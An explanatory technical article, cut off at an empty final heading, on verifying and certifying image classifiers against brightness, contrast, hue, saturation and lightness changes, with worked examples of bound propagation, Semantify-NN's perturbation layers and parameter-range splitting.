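# Verified and certified robustness of image classifiers to brightness, contrast, hue and saturation changes

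## What does it mean to certify a classifier against a change of colour?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". People expect the label to stay the same under ordinary changes of colour, such as when a car is photographed at dusk or editing software makes the photograph paler or greener. Networks often fail to do this. In *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), random brightness shifts of up to 40% of the pixel scale cut an undefended classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 74.4% to about 20%. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) had earlier cut a standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7% by randomly shifting the hue and saturation of small photographs, trying up to 1,000 shifts per picture. *SCOOTER* (2025),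 a framework for testing altered images on human viewers, lists this as the first colour-based attack not limited to small pixel changes. The attack helped to motivate the search for guarantees.

To certify a classifier on a given picture is to prove that its label stays the same for every strength of a colour change within a given range. There are two main ways to prove this. Verification computes bounds on the outputs of a trained network without altering it. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) does this for brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. Randomised smoothing, used by Li and colleagues, builds a new classifier that returns the label the original network gives most often to randomly altered copies of the picture, and derives the guarantee from that label's lead over the others.

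### The colour changes and their formulas

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 1 for its red, green and blue light. These numbers form a list x, which has 3,072 entries for a picture from CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 photographs in ten classes) and 150,528 for an ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. MNIST pictures are grey handwritten digits with one number per pixel, so x has 784 entries. Researchers in this area also use GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The network computes a score f_j(x) for each class j, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

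Brightness and contrast act on every number in the list in the same way:

x ↦ (1 + c)x + b

The colour parameters are b, the brightness shift, and c, the contrast change. Both are 0 for the unchanged picture. A positive c also makes the picture brighter, because multiplying by 1 + c stretches values away from black rather than from mid-grey. If a value falls outside the interval from 0 to 1, software clips it, setting it to the nearest end of the interval.

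Li and colleagues report their results in this form but prove their theorem for e^k(x + b), which applies the shift before the multiplication. Both forms describe the same family of changes, but with different parameter values. For example, a change with c = 0.2 and b = 0.1 in the first form has k = 0.18 and a shift of 0.083 in the second.

HSL is another way to describe a colour, by its hue, saturation and lightness. For example, a burnt orange pixel might have red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2. Its lightness l is the average of the largest and smallest of these values, here 0.5. The gap d between those two values is 0.6. Saturation s is that gap divided by the largest gap possible at the same lightness, d / (1 − |2l − 1|), which is also 0.6 here. Hue h is the position on the colour wheel, which Mohapatra and colleagues measure from 0 to 6 instead of from 0 to 360 degrees. One hue unit is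 therefore 60 degrees, the distance from red (0) to yellow (1) or from yellow to green (2). The orange pixel has a hue of one third of a unit, or 20 degrees.

A change in HSL adds a number to one of the three coordinates, leaves the other two alone and converts the result back to red, green and blue:

- A hue shift ε replaces h by h + ε, wrapping round at 6. The largest and smallest values of the pixel keep their sizes but may pass to other channels, while the middle value slides between them.
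- A saturation shift replaces s by s′ = s + ε, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1. Each channel value v becomes l + (s′/s)(v − l), so the colour moves towards the grey of the same lightness or away from it.
- A lightness shift replaces l by l′ = l + ε, again clipped. Each v becomes l′ + (v − l)(1 − |2l′ − 1|)/(1 − |2l − 1|), which runs to pure black at l′ = 0 and to pure white at l′ = 1.

Applied to the orange pixel, the formulas give these values.

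| Change | Colour parameter | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | b = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Contrast | c = 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Contrast and brightness | c = 0.2, b = 0.1 | 1.00 (1.06 before clipping) | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Hue | +1 unit (60°) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Saturation | −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Lightness | +0.2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

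The table shows the difference between brightness and lightness, which are easy to confuse. A brightness shift of 0.2 adds the same amount to all three channels. A lightness shift of 0.2 adds 0.08 to the red and 0.32 to the blue because it moves the pixel towards white.

The saturation formula fails for a pure grey pixel, where s is 0 and the colour has no hue. Software commonly gives such pixels a hue of 0 by convention, so a positive saturation shift tints them red.

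HSV is similar to HSL but replaces lightness with value, the largest of the three channels. The orange pixel has a value of 0.8. White and pure red both have a value of 1, whereas their HSL lightnesses are 1 and 0.5. HSV also defines saturation differently, dividing the gap d by the largest channel, so the orange pixel has a saturation of 0.75 in HSV and 0.6 in HSL. Setting its saturation to zero turns it into a mid-grey of 0.5 in HSL and a much lighter grey of 0.8 in HSV. The two saturations can differ widely near white. For example, a very pale yellow with channels 1, 1 and 0.9 has a saturation of 1 in HSL and 0.1 in HSV.

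Hue is the same in HSL and HSV, and a hue shift produces the same picture in both, so a certificate for hue in HSL also holds in HSV. A certificate for saturation in HSL does not necessarily hold in HSV. This matters when comparing Hosseini and Poovendran's attacks, which use HSV, with Mohapatra and colleagues' verification, which uses HSL.

The units of hue also need checking, because they differ between papers. Hosseini and Poovendran measure hue from 0 to 1 around the whole colour wheel. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses radians, from 0 to 2π. A hue shift of 0.5 is therefore 180 degrees in the first paper, about 29 degrees in the second and 30 degrees for Mohapatra and colleagues.

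### One parameter, one curve

A picture with 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Varying one colour parameter moves the point along a curve. For brightness, the curve is a straight line until a value reaches 0 or 1. The line then bends, because the clipped value stays fixed while the others keep changing. Hue traces a closed loop, since a shift of 6 units restores the original picture. A single pixel follows a hexagon, with a corner wherever its hue passes a whole number, and the path of the full picture bends whenever any pixel reaches a corner.

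Varying two parameters at once produces a surface of pictures. For brightness and contrast, this surface is flat, apart from clipping, because every picture on it is a multiple of the original plus a multiple of pure white. The surface stays two-dimensional however many pixels the picture has. The classifier must get every picture on it right, including some that lie far from the original, but the low dimension can make a proof feasible.

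### Attack, grid search and certificate

An attack searches the allowed range for a colour parameter that changes the label. The simplest method is to try parameters at random. Someone with access to the network's internals can do better, and Sun and colleagues describe the usual procedure for hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. It starts from a random parameter, computes the direction in which the network's error grows, takes a small step that way, moves the parameter back into its range if it has left it, and repeats. One altered picture with the wrong label disproves the guarantee, but failing to find one does not prove it.

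A grid search cannot by itself certify a classifier against a colour change, even when the change has only one or two parameters. It runs the network at evenly spaced parameter values, for instance at every hundredth of a hue unit, which takes 600 runs per picture. But the parameter is a real number, so any grid leaves some values untested. Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate this with rotation. If someone tests a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees and the label holds at 30 degrees and at the next angle, 30.00009, the network may still fail somewhere between the two. Such a failure may be unlikely, but the grid cannot rule it out. A proof also needs a bound on how much the network's scores can change between neighbouring grid points.

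A certificate covers the gaps. Write φ(x, α) for the picture x after a colour change with parameter α, and S for the parameter range. For a classifier h, the certificate is the statement

h(φ(x, α)) = h(x) for every α in S.

Let c now stand for the class with the highest score on the unchanged picture. A verifier has to show that c stays ahead of every other class over the whole range, meaning that the smallest value of f_c − f_j, taken over all α in S and all other classes j, is above zero. Finding that value exactly generally takes too much computation for a network of useful size, so verifiers compute a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the certificate holds. If it is negative, the network may have a real failure, or the bound may just be too loose to tell.

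For any one picture, the true limit of safe colour change usually lies between the largest parameter that the verifier can certify and the smallest parameter at which an attack succeeds. When these two bounds are close, a better verifier could certify only a slightly larger parameter for that picture.

Verification in this sense gives deterministic certificates. Certificates from smoothing by random sampling hold with a stated confidence, because the vote over altered copies is estimated from a sample. Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error. Smoothing certificates also apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. Neither kind of certificate guarantees that the label is correct, so a network that labels a truck as a frog at every brightness from −0.4 to 0.4 can have a valid certificate.

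### Two ways to report the result

Mohapatra and colleagues report the largest certified parameter for each image, averaged over 200 random test images. The verifier tests a range, widening it if the proof succeeds and narrowing it if the proof fails, until it finds the widest range it can certify. The result is in the units of the colour parameter. For example, the average hue shift is given in units of 60 degrees.

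Li and colleagues fix the range in advance and measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same over the whole range. They use 500 test images from each dataset and write the range as, for example, b ± 40%, which means every brightness shift from −0.4 to 0.4. Since a certified image must withstand any attack within the range, certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack (apart from the small chance of error in the sampling), which in turn cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

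The average certified shift cannot be converted into certified accuracy at a fixed range, or the reverse. Suppose a network labels all ten test pictures correctly, and the verifier certifies five of them up to a brightness shift of 0.5 and the other five not at all. The average certified shift is 0.25, and certified accuracy is 50% for any range up to ±0.5. A second network, also correct on all ten, has a limit of 0.19 on each picture, so its average is lower. Its certified accuracy is 100% at ±0.15 and zero at ±0.2. The average alone doesn't show how many pictures have no useful guarantee. Certified accuracy at one range gives the share of pictures certified there, but not how narrowly each one passed or failed.

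### Why certificates for lp balls do not help

Most work on certified robustness has dealt with a different threat, an adversary who may change each pixel value independently as long as the overall change stays small. The allowed images form an lp ball around the original. In the l∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value, and in the l2 norm it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Verifiers for these balls existed before anyone certified robustness to hue changes, which raises the question of whether they already cover colour.

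Certificates for l∞ and l2 balls of the usual sizes cover only small colour changes. Ignoring clipping, a brightness shift of 0.4 has an l∞ size of 0.4, but the usual l∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. A certificate at that radius therefore covers brightness shifts of only up to about 0.03. If the picture has even one fully saturated pixel, it covers hue shifts of only up to about 2 degrees. The l2 norm is even less suitable, because the size of a shift grows with the number of values in the picture. A brightness shift of b has l2 size |b|√n for a picture of n values, so a shift of 0.4 has a size of about 22 on CIFAR-10 and 155 on ImageNet. By comparison, when Li and colleagues add arbitrary pixel noise to a rotation and a brightness shift, they allow the noise an l2 size of 0.05.

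A stronger verifier for larger balls would not solve the problem either. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck differ by at most 0.8 in every pixel value, their l∞ balls of radius 0.4 overlap, and no classifier can give the pictures in the overlap both labels. At radius 0.5, every ball contains the same blank grey image. Balls this large cannot be certified for most pictures because the classifier's label changes somewhere inside them, although it may well stay constant along the brightness line through each ball.

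The l∞ ball doesn't capture how pixel values change together. A brightness shift raises all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture or lowers them all, but the ball also includes pictures in which some values rise and others fall, in any pattern. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect by giving an l∞ verifier the interval that each pixel value can reach under a hue shift. On one CIFAR-10 network, the verifier certified an average shift of only 0.028 units (under 2 degrees), while a grid search found the first failures at about 1.5 units (87 degrees).

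## How can a verifier reason about brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness?

A verifier must find a lower bound on the predicted class's lead, f_c − f_j, over a whole range of colour parameters. It can do this because a network consists of simple steps. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to each sum. Most layers then apply the ReLU, r(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The verifier tracks a set of possible values through these steps instead of a single image.

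Tracking the set exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, so most practical verifiers enclose it in a larger set with a simpler shape. A larger enclosure gives a looser bound on the lead. For colour changes, much of the looseness comes from treating pixel values that change together as if they changed independently.

### Intervals

The simplest bound propagation records only the lowest and highest values that each number in the network can take. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and input i lies between l_i and u_i. The verifier finds the lowest possible sum by using l_i wherever the weight is positive and u_i wherever it is negative, and finds the highest by doing the opposite. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from r(l) to r(u). The verifier repeats these steps layer by layer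 until it has an interval for the lead. If the lower end is above zero, the picture has a certificate.

Take a picture with two pixels, both 0.5, and a classifier whose lead is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. A brightness shift b between −0.2 and 0.2 lets each pixel range from 0.3 to 0.7. The difference x₁ − x₂ then lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the lead lies between −0.3 and 0.5. The lower end is negative, so the verifier proves nothing. The true lead, however, is 0.1 at every brightness:

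(0.5 + b) − (0.5 + b) + 0.1 = 0.1

The value −0.3 comes from the picture (0.3, 0.7), in which one pixel has darkened and the other has brightened. No brightness shift produces this picture, but the two intervals allow it. Because the classifier gets (0.3, 0.7) wrong, even an exact verifier would fail if its input were two separate intervals, which don't record that both pixels depend on the same b.

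Intervals would lose that fact again at the next layer. Suppose the classifier has two hidden neurons, and its lead is

r(x₁ − 0.4) − r(x₂ − 0.4) + 0.1.

Under the same brightness shifts, each neuron takes values from 0 to 0.3. Both neurons always have the same value, so the true lead is still 0.1. Interval analysis treats the two values as unrelated, so it can only place the lead between −0.2 and 0.4.

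### Linear bounds

A more precise verifier records two linear functions for each neuron, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. A weighted sum of linear functions is itself linear, so the verifier loses no precision on weighted sums. Only the ReLU needs an approximation, and only when its input z can be either negative or positive. The ReLU outputs z unchanged if z is positive over the whole range, and zero if z is always negative.

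Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, handle the remaining case with two parallel lines. For an input between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, they use

u·z / (u − l) ≤ r(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Neither line is ever further from the true value than −l·u / (u − l). For z between −1 and 3, the lower line is 0.75z and the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), so the largest error is 0.75, whereas the plain interval from 0 to 3 can be wrong by as much as 3. Small errors matter because they grow in later layers. On three small MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues found that the lines gave output ranges about half as wide as those from naive interval arithmetic.

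Linear bounds solve the example with two hidden neurons, provided that the verifier writes them in terms of b. The input to each ReLU is 0.1 + b, which runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so both lines have a slope of 0.75. Each neuron's value lies between 0.075 + 0.75b and 0.15 + 0.75b. To bound the lead from below, the verifier takes the lower line for the neuron that counts positively and the upper line for the one that counts negatively:

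(0.075 + 0.75b) − (0.15 + 0.75b) + 0.1 = 0.025

The terms in b cancel, the bound is positive, and the picture has its certificate.

If the verifier writes the same lines in terms of the pixels, the lower bound on the lead is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.025. When each pixel can range independently from 0.3 to 0.7, this can fall to −0.275, which is lower than the −0.2 from plain intervals. Linear bounds therefore don't help much with colour if the verifier starts from an l∞ ball, because the ball has already discarded the dependencies between pixels, even though the bounds preserve those between neurons.

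The verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly both propagate linear bounds. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes interval bound propagation as the special case in which both bounding lines have a slope of zero. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* names α,β-CROWN, a later member of the CROWN family, as the state of the art.

### Brightness and contrast as linear changes

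Wang and colleagues checked brightness and contrast in 2018 with a verifier called Neurify. For brightness, Neurify halves the intervals of all the pixels at once and checks the darker and brighter halves separately, repeating this where necessary. In the first two-pixel example, halving once bounds the lead between −0.1 and 0.3. Two more halvings give eight pieces, and the lead is at least 0.05 in each.

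This shortcut works only because the pixels change together. Halving two independent intervals gives four boxes, and halving 3,072 intervals gives 2^3072. The brightness line passes through only two of these boxes, the one where every pixel is darker and the one where every pixel is brighter, so the verifier can skip the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of change on DAVE, a network with about 10,000 ReLUs that takes a road picture and outputs a steering angle. They counted a picture as safe if no allowed change moved the angle by 30 degrees or more. They tested ten random pictures for each setting, with a one-hour limit. When each pixel value could change independently by up to 10, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255, Neurify found a failure for all ten pictures. When all the values had to shift together by up to 10, it proved all ten safe. The sample is small, but loose bounds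 cannot explain the difference, because the failures in the l∞ ball were actual pictures that moved the steering angle by at least 30 degrees.

Neurify proved fewer pictures safe at larger brightness and contrast shifts. At a brightness range of 100, it proved one picture safe, found failures for seven and ran out of time on two. For contrast, it proved all ten pictures safe when the multiplier went down to 0.99 or up to 1.01, but only one when it went down to 0.5. Seven of the other nine runs reached the time limit, so the low count reflects the verifier's limits as much as the network's robustness.

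Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, built brightness and contrast into DeepG, a system mainly for rotation, translation, scaling and shearing. After a geometric change gives a pixel the value p, DeepG replaces p with αp + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. It then computes a lower and an upper bound on each pixel's value, both linear functions of all the parameters. Because every pixel's bounds use the same parameters, they preserve relationships between pixels that separate intervals lose. DeepG passes these bounds to DeepPoly, which propagates them through the network.

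If only brightness and contrast change, p is a fixed number and αp + β is already linear in α and β. The lower and upper functions are then the same, and the description of the pictures is exact. The harder case is a combination with rotation, say, because p then changes with the angle and α multiplies it. DeepG deals with such combinations in three steps:

1. It samples some parameter values, computes the pixel at each of them and fits a linear function that lies below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible.
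2. It bounds how far the fitted function could rise above the true pixel value between the samples. To do this, it uses a limit on how fast the pixel value can change with the parameters.
3. It lowers the function by that amount, so that the bound holds at every parameter. It finds the upper function in the same way.

Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of a rotated MNIST digit. They sample five angles between 0 and 45 degrees and get the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians. They then find that this line may be too high by up to 0.08, so they subtract that amount and a tolerance of 0.02 to get the final lower bound on the pixel's value, 0.97 − 0.90φ.

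This method avoids some looseness by bounding the whole transformation at once, since bounding each operation separately makes the bounds looser at every step. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, Balunović and colleagues certified 90% of the pictures with DeepG, 14% with separate linear bounds and none with plain intervals.

DeepG's experiments include brightness and contrast changes only in combination with geometric changes, so they do not show the effect of either colour change alone. The formula αp + β also omits clipping. In the tests, contrast changed by at most 5% and brightness by at most 0.01, which can take a white pixel to 1.06. Image software would clip this value to 1, but the certificate covers the unclipped image and does not automatically cover the clipped one. The difference is small at these settings but would matter for a brightness shift of 0.4.

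### Putting the colour change inside the network

Mohapatra and colleagues' system, Semantify-NN, instead puts a semantic perturbation layer in front of the network. This layer takes the colour parameters as input and outputs the altered picture. The combined network therefore takes one number for hue, saturation or lightness, or two for brightness and contrast, in place of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary verifier for lp balls can check the combined network, because the ball is now an interval or a small box of colour parameters.

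The layer's weights and constants contain one picture's pixel values, so the verifier needs a new layer for each picture, while the classifier that follows it stays the same. The verifier can follow the parameter through the layer only if the colour formulas are in a form it can handle, so Mohapatra and colleagues wrote them as weighted sums and ReLUs.

Brightness and contrast, with clipping, need two ReLUs for each pixel value x:

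r((1 + c)x + b) − r((1 + c)x + b − 1)

The first ReLU keeps the value from falling below 0, and the second subtracts any excess above 1. For example, the unclipped value 1.06 becomes 1.06 − 0.06 = 1. Since x is fixed, the expression inside each ReLU is linear in both c and b. One linear layer could not produce Li and colleagues' form, e^k(x + b), because its parameters multiply each other and k is in an exponent.

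The layer is exact for every pixel that stays between 0 and 1 over the whole parameter range, but the bounds are looser for pixels that are clipped. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and b runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the unclipped value 0.9 + b runs from 0.7 to 1.1. With the parallel lines of Wang and colleagues, the clipped value lies between 0.85 + 0.75b and 0.925 + 0.75b. The gap is 0.075, compared with 0.3 for the plain interval from 0.7 to 1, and the bounds still depend on b, so they can still cancel against those of other pixels. Pictures with large white or black areas are harder to certify because many of their pixels are clipped.

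### Hue

For hue, the layer uses the pixel's smallest channel value, m, and the gap d between its largest and smallest values. Neither changes when the hue does. Each channel has the value m + d·φ, where φ runs between 0 and 1 and depends on the new hue h′ = h + ε:

- Red: φ = 1 − r(h′ − 1) + r(h′ − 2) + r(h′ − 4) − r(h′ − 5)
- Green: φ = r(h′) − r(h′ − 1) − r(h′ − 3) + r(h′ − 4)
- Blue: φ = r(h′ − 2) − r(h′ − 3) − r(h′ − 5) + r(h′ − 6)

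Each ReLU adds a point where the slope changes. Red, for instance, stays at its maximum until h′ = 1, falls to its minimum at 2, stays there until 4 and returns to its maximum at 5.

Take the orange pixel from the table of colour changes, with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2. Its hue is 1/3, m is 0.2 and d is 0.6. A shift of 4 units, or 240 degrees, gives h′ = 13/3, or about 4.33. The formulas then give:

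- Red: φ = 1 − 10/3 + 7/3 + 1/3 − 0 = 1/3, so the channel is 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4.
- Green: φ = 13/3 − 10/3 − 4/3 + 1/3 = 0, so the channel is 0.2.
- Blue: φ = 7/3 − 4/3 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the channel is 0.8.

The result is a bluish violet with the same largest, middle and smallest values as the orange.

These formulas hold for h′ from 0 to 6. Mohapatra and colleagues bring other values back into this interval by adding or subtracting 6. The orange pixel's h′ leaves the interval when the hue shift falls below −1/3. A ReLU cannot produce the jump from 0 to 6, but the colour is continuous there because both ends are pure red. The layer can therefore extend the formulas past 6, or below 0, with more ReLUs that have corners at the next whole numbers.

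Cohen and colleagues argue that Semantify-NN often produces loose bounds because it bounds each operation separately. Their criticism concerns rotation and other geometric changes, whose formulas are much more curved. For colour changes, whether it applies depends on the width of the range. If a pixel meets no corner within the range, every ReLU in its formula is exact. If it meets one, only one ReLU needs an approximation, and bounding the whole formula at once would not give a tighter bound.

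Bounding each ReLU separately loses precision when the range includes two or more corners. For example, when h′ runs from 0.5 to 2.5, the red channel has corners at 1 and 2. Bounding the two ReLUs separately with parallel lines puts φ between 0.875 − 0.5h′ and 1.625 − 0.5h′, a gap of 0.75. The closest parallel lines around the whole curve are 4/3 − (2/3)h′ and 5/3 − (2/3)h′, a gap of only 1/3. Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, could avoid this loss by treating φ as a single activation function, because it accepts any activation function given linear bounds for it.

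### Saturation and grey pixels

For a pixel of lightness l and a saturation shift from s to s′ = s + ε, the layer turns a channel value v into

l + ((v − l) / s) · (r(s′) − r(s′ − 1)).

The difference between the two ReLUs is s′ clipped to the interval from 0 to 1. The two corners are one unit apart, so a pixel's range of s′ can include both only if the parameter range is at least one unit wide.

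The formula divides by s, so it fails for grey pixels, where s is 0, and Mohapatra and colleagues' description of the layer gives no rule for them. The layer could set the weight (v − l) / s to zero, so that grey stays grey, or follow the software convention that tints grey red. For a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 and a saturation shift of +0.3, a zero weight leaves the pixel unchanged, while the software convention gives red 0.65, green 0.35 and blue 0.35.

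A saturation certificate under one rule doesn't cover the other. Many photographs contain large areas of grey, such as roads, cloudy skies and metal, and in these the two rules give visibly different pictures. Anyone who uses a certificate therefore needs to know which rule the layer followed.

Almost-grey pixels also cause trouble, even though the formula is defined for them. Image files usually store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A pixel stored as (128, 127, 127) looks grey but has a hue of red, and one stored as (127, 127, 128) has a hue of blue. After a saturation shift of +0.3, the first is about (0.65, 0.35, 0.35) and the second about (0.35, 0.35, 0.65). The tint therefore depends on a difference of one step in one channel, which could easily be camera noise. The proof is still valid, because the picture is fixed and therefore so are the weights. But a positive saturation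 shift can cover a grey area with coloured speckles, and the classifier has to withstand these too.

### Lightness and a misprint in its formula

For a lightness shift to l′ = l + ε, the layer needs two functions of l′. One is the clipped l′ itself, which is r(l′) − r(l′ − 1), as for saturation. The other is 1 − |2l′ − 1|, the room that the new lightness leaves for colour. For this expression, the preprint of Mohapatra and colleagues' paper prints this ReLU form:

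1 − r(2l′) + 2r(2l′ − 1) − r(2l′ − 2)

The two expressions disagree. At l′ = 0, 0.5 and 1, the expression 1 − |2l′ − 1| equals 0, 1 and 0. The printed ReLU form gives 1, 0 and 1, which is |2l′ − 1|. The correct form is

r(2l′) − 2r(2l′ − 1) + r(2l′ − 2).

This expression rises from 0 to 1 as l′ goes from 0 to 0.5, falls back to 0 at l′ = 1 and stays at 0 outside that interval. For the orange pixel, with l = 0.5 and a lightness shift of +0.2, it gives 1.4 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.6. The red channel becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, the value in the earlier table.

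The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. The preprint gives the correct expression on the line above it, and a program that used the printed ReLU form would fail immediately. Even with no shift, it would turn the orange pixel mid-grey, so the verifier would start from the wrong image.

The lightness formula divides by 1 − |2l − 1|, which is zero for pure black and pure white. Setting the weight to zero there is reasonable, since it makes black turn grey as it lightens. But pixels close to black can behave oddly. A pixel stored as (1, 0, 0) looks black but has an HSL saturation of 1, so a lightness shift of +0.3 turns it a strong dark red of about (0.60, 0, 0), while the same shift turns a truly black pixel beside it into a grey of 0.3.

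### How much the layer gains

Mohapatra and colleagues tested the layer against two baselines that use pixel intervals. The weaker one lets every pixel value change by as much as the colour shift can change any single value. The better one gives each pixel value its own interval. The researchers applied the same existing verifiers, which propagate linear bounds, to the baselines and to networks with the layer, so the comparison measures the effect of describing the colour change with the layer instead of pixel intervals.

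The main table covers hue, saturation and lightness on two CIFAR-10 networks and two GTSRB networks. Before any splitting of the parameter range, the average certified range with the layer was about 8 to 47 times the range from the better baseline:

| Change | Gain over the better pixel-interval baseline |
|---|---|
| Hue | about 8 to 12 times |
| Saturation | about 9 to 25 times |
| Lightness | about 27 to 47 times |

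These ratios come from dividing one column of results by the other. Mohapatra and colleagues report gains from 7.58 to 46 because their CIFAR-10 rows give the increase over the baseline, which is one less than the ratio. The highest ratios are imprecise because the baseline ranges for lightness are so small that the table shows them to one significant digit. Rounding alone could put the ratio of 47 anywhere from about 30 to 95.

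The paper's introduction claims a larger gain before splitting, of two to three orders of magnitude over the baselines. The table does not support this, because even against the weaker baseline the certified ranges are about 40 to 110 times as wide, or two orders of magnitude at best. The layer still widens the range considerably in all twelve comparisons, which cover both fully connected and convolutional networks.

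Some looseness remains even with the layer. Without splitting, the average certified range was 18% to 92% of the average range at which a grid search found a failure. Part of the gap comes from a limit on linear bounds that Mohapatra and colleagues prove. When a verifier that uses these bounds certifies a set of pictures in a single pass, it also certifies every blend of those pictures. This does no harm for brightness without clipping, because a blend of two brightness shifts is another brightness shift. But blending two hue shifts can give a colour that no hue shift produces. For example, shifting the orange pixel by 180 degrees gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.8), and an equal blend of this with the original is grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

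A single pass covering hue shifts up to 180 degrees would therefore also have to prove that the classifier recognises a grey version of the picture. If the classifier fails on that version, the pass cannot succeed, even if the classifier is right at every hue. Splitting the range avoids this problem because each piece contains only pictures with similar hues.

### Recent verifiers

The colour layers contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, so verifiers for ReLU networks can in principle accept them without modification. Several families of these verifiers now exist. *NNV3* (2026) lists bound propagation (e.g. α,β-CROWN), logic-based solvers (e.g. Marabou) and methods that track geometric shapes through the network. Semantify-NN's experiments used verifiers from 2018 and 2019, so its results before splitting do not show what a current verifier would achieve with the same layers.

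*veriFIRE* (2026) uses the same design to check a wildfire detector. It puts a linear layer in front of the detector. The layer takes a single input, s, and outputs a background picture plus s times the pattern of a fire, so the verifier can check the detector over a range of fire intensities. Varying s is close to changing the brightness of one part of the picture. Like DeepG's formula for brightness, the layer does not clip its output.

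A smaller input can make verification easier even when it requires a deeper network. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares two ways of verifying a driving network under brightness and other image changes. One applies α,β-CROWN to the network with a separate range for every pixel. The other checks a combined network with many more layers but an input about 600 times smaller, and the paper attributes the easier computation to the smaller input. That input is not a brightness parameter, so the result supports the general idea of putting a layer in front of the network more than Semantify-NN's specific colour formulas.

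Cohen and colleagues show how to include in a verifier a transformation that is too curved to represent with a few ReLUs. They rewrote DeepG's three steps to run efficiently on graphics processors, with speed-ups of up to 526 times. They packaged the transformation as a custom operation inside auto_LiRPA, an open-source verifier that propagates linear bounds. The user supplies the image and the parameter range, and the operation computes linear bounds for every pixel. So far it covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and a colour change would need its own operation.

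## How much does splitting the parameter range help?

Mohapatra and colleagues built the colour change into the network, but the ranges they certified in one pass still mostly fell well short of the first failures found by grid search. Cutting the range into pieces and verifying each one separately brought thirteen of their fifteen average ranges for hue, saturation and lightness to at least 90% of the grid-search limit. Splitting increases running time, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose the pieces.

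### Why wide ranges give loose bounds

Over a narrow parameter range, few ReLUs have inputs that can change sign, so few need to be approximated. Widening the range increases the number that do, and also increases the gap between the two lines that bound each one.

In the earlier two-pixel picture, both pixels are 0.5 and the lead is r(x₁ − 0.4) − r(x₂ − 0.4) + 0.1. For brightness shifts up to ±0.2, linear bounds proved a lead of at least 0.025. For shifts up to ±0.4, the input to each ReLU ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, and the gap between the lines grows from 0.075 to 0.1875. The lower bound on the lead falls to 0.1 − 0.1875 = −0.0875, so the proof fails, although the true lead is still 0.1 for every shift.

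Splitting the range at b = 0 makes the proof succeed. In the darker half, the inputs run from −0.3 to 0.1, the gap is again 0.075, and the lead is at least 0.025. In the brighter half, both inputs are always positive, so the ReLUs need no approximation and the bound is exactly 0.1.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, show the same effect in a slightly larger network, using pixel noise. The bound on the lead stays at 2.8 until the first ReLU can change sign. It then falls by 1 for each unit of added range, and by 2.2 per unit once a second ReLU can change sign. In a large network, many more ReLUs become able to change sign as the range grows, so the bound falls along a nearly exponential curve.

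### What a single pass cannot prove

A single pass cannot certify some wide ranges, even if its lines are as tight as possible. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a pass that certifies a set of images also certifies every pixel-by-pixel weighted average of them, so it must fail if any of those averages is misclassified.

For each class, the pass produces a lower and an upper linear function of the pixels. It certifies an image when the lower function for the predicted class is above the upper function for every other class. A linear function's value on a mixture of images is the same mixture of its values on the original images, so if the inequality holds for the originals, it also holds for the mixture. The lines that bound each neuron's activation also remain valid, because the neuron's weighted sum on the mixture lies between its values on the originals and so stays within the interval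 for which the verifier drew the lines. The same argument works at every layer.

Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of two pictures of a 3 whose average looks like an 8. A good classifier should label the average as 8, but a single pass that certified both pictures as 3 would also prove that the classifier labels their average as 3. The two pictures therefore need separate passes.

Among colour changes, this matters most for wide hue ranges. For brightness, splitting is mainly a way to tighten the ReLU bounds.

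### Counting the pieces

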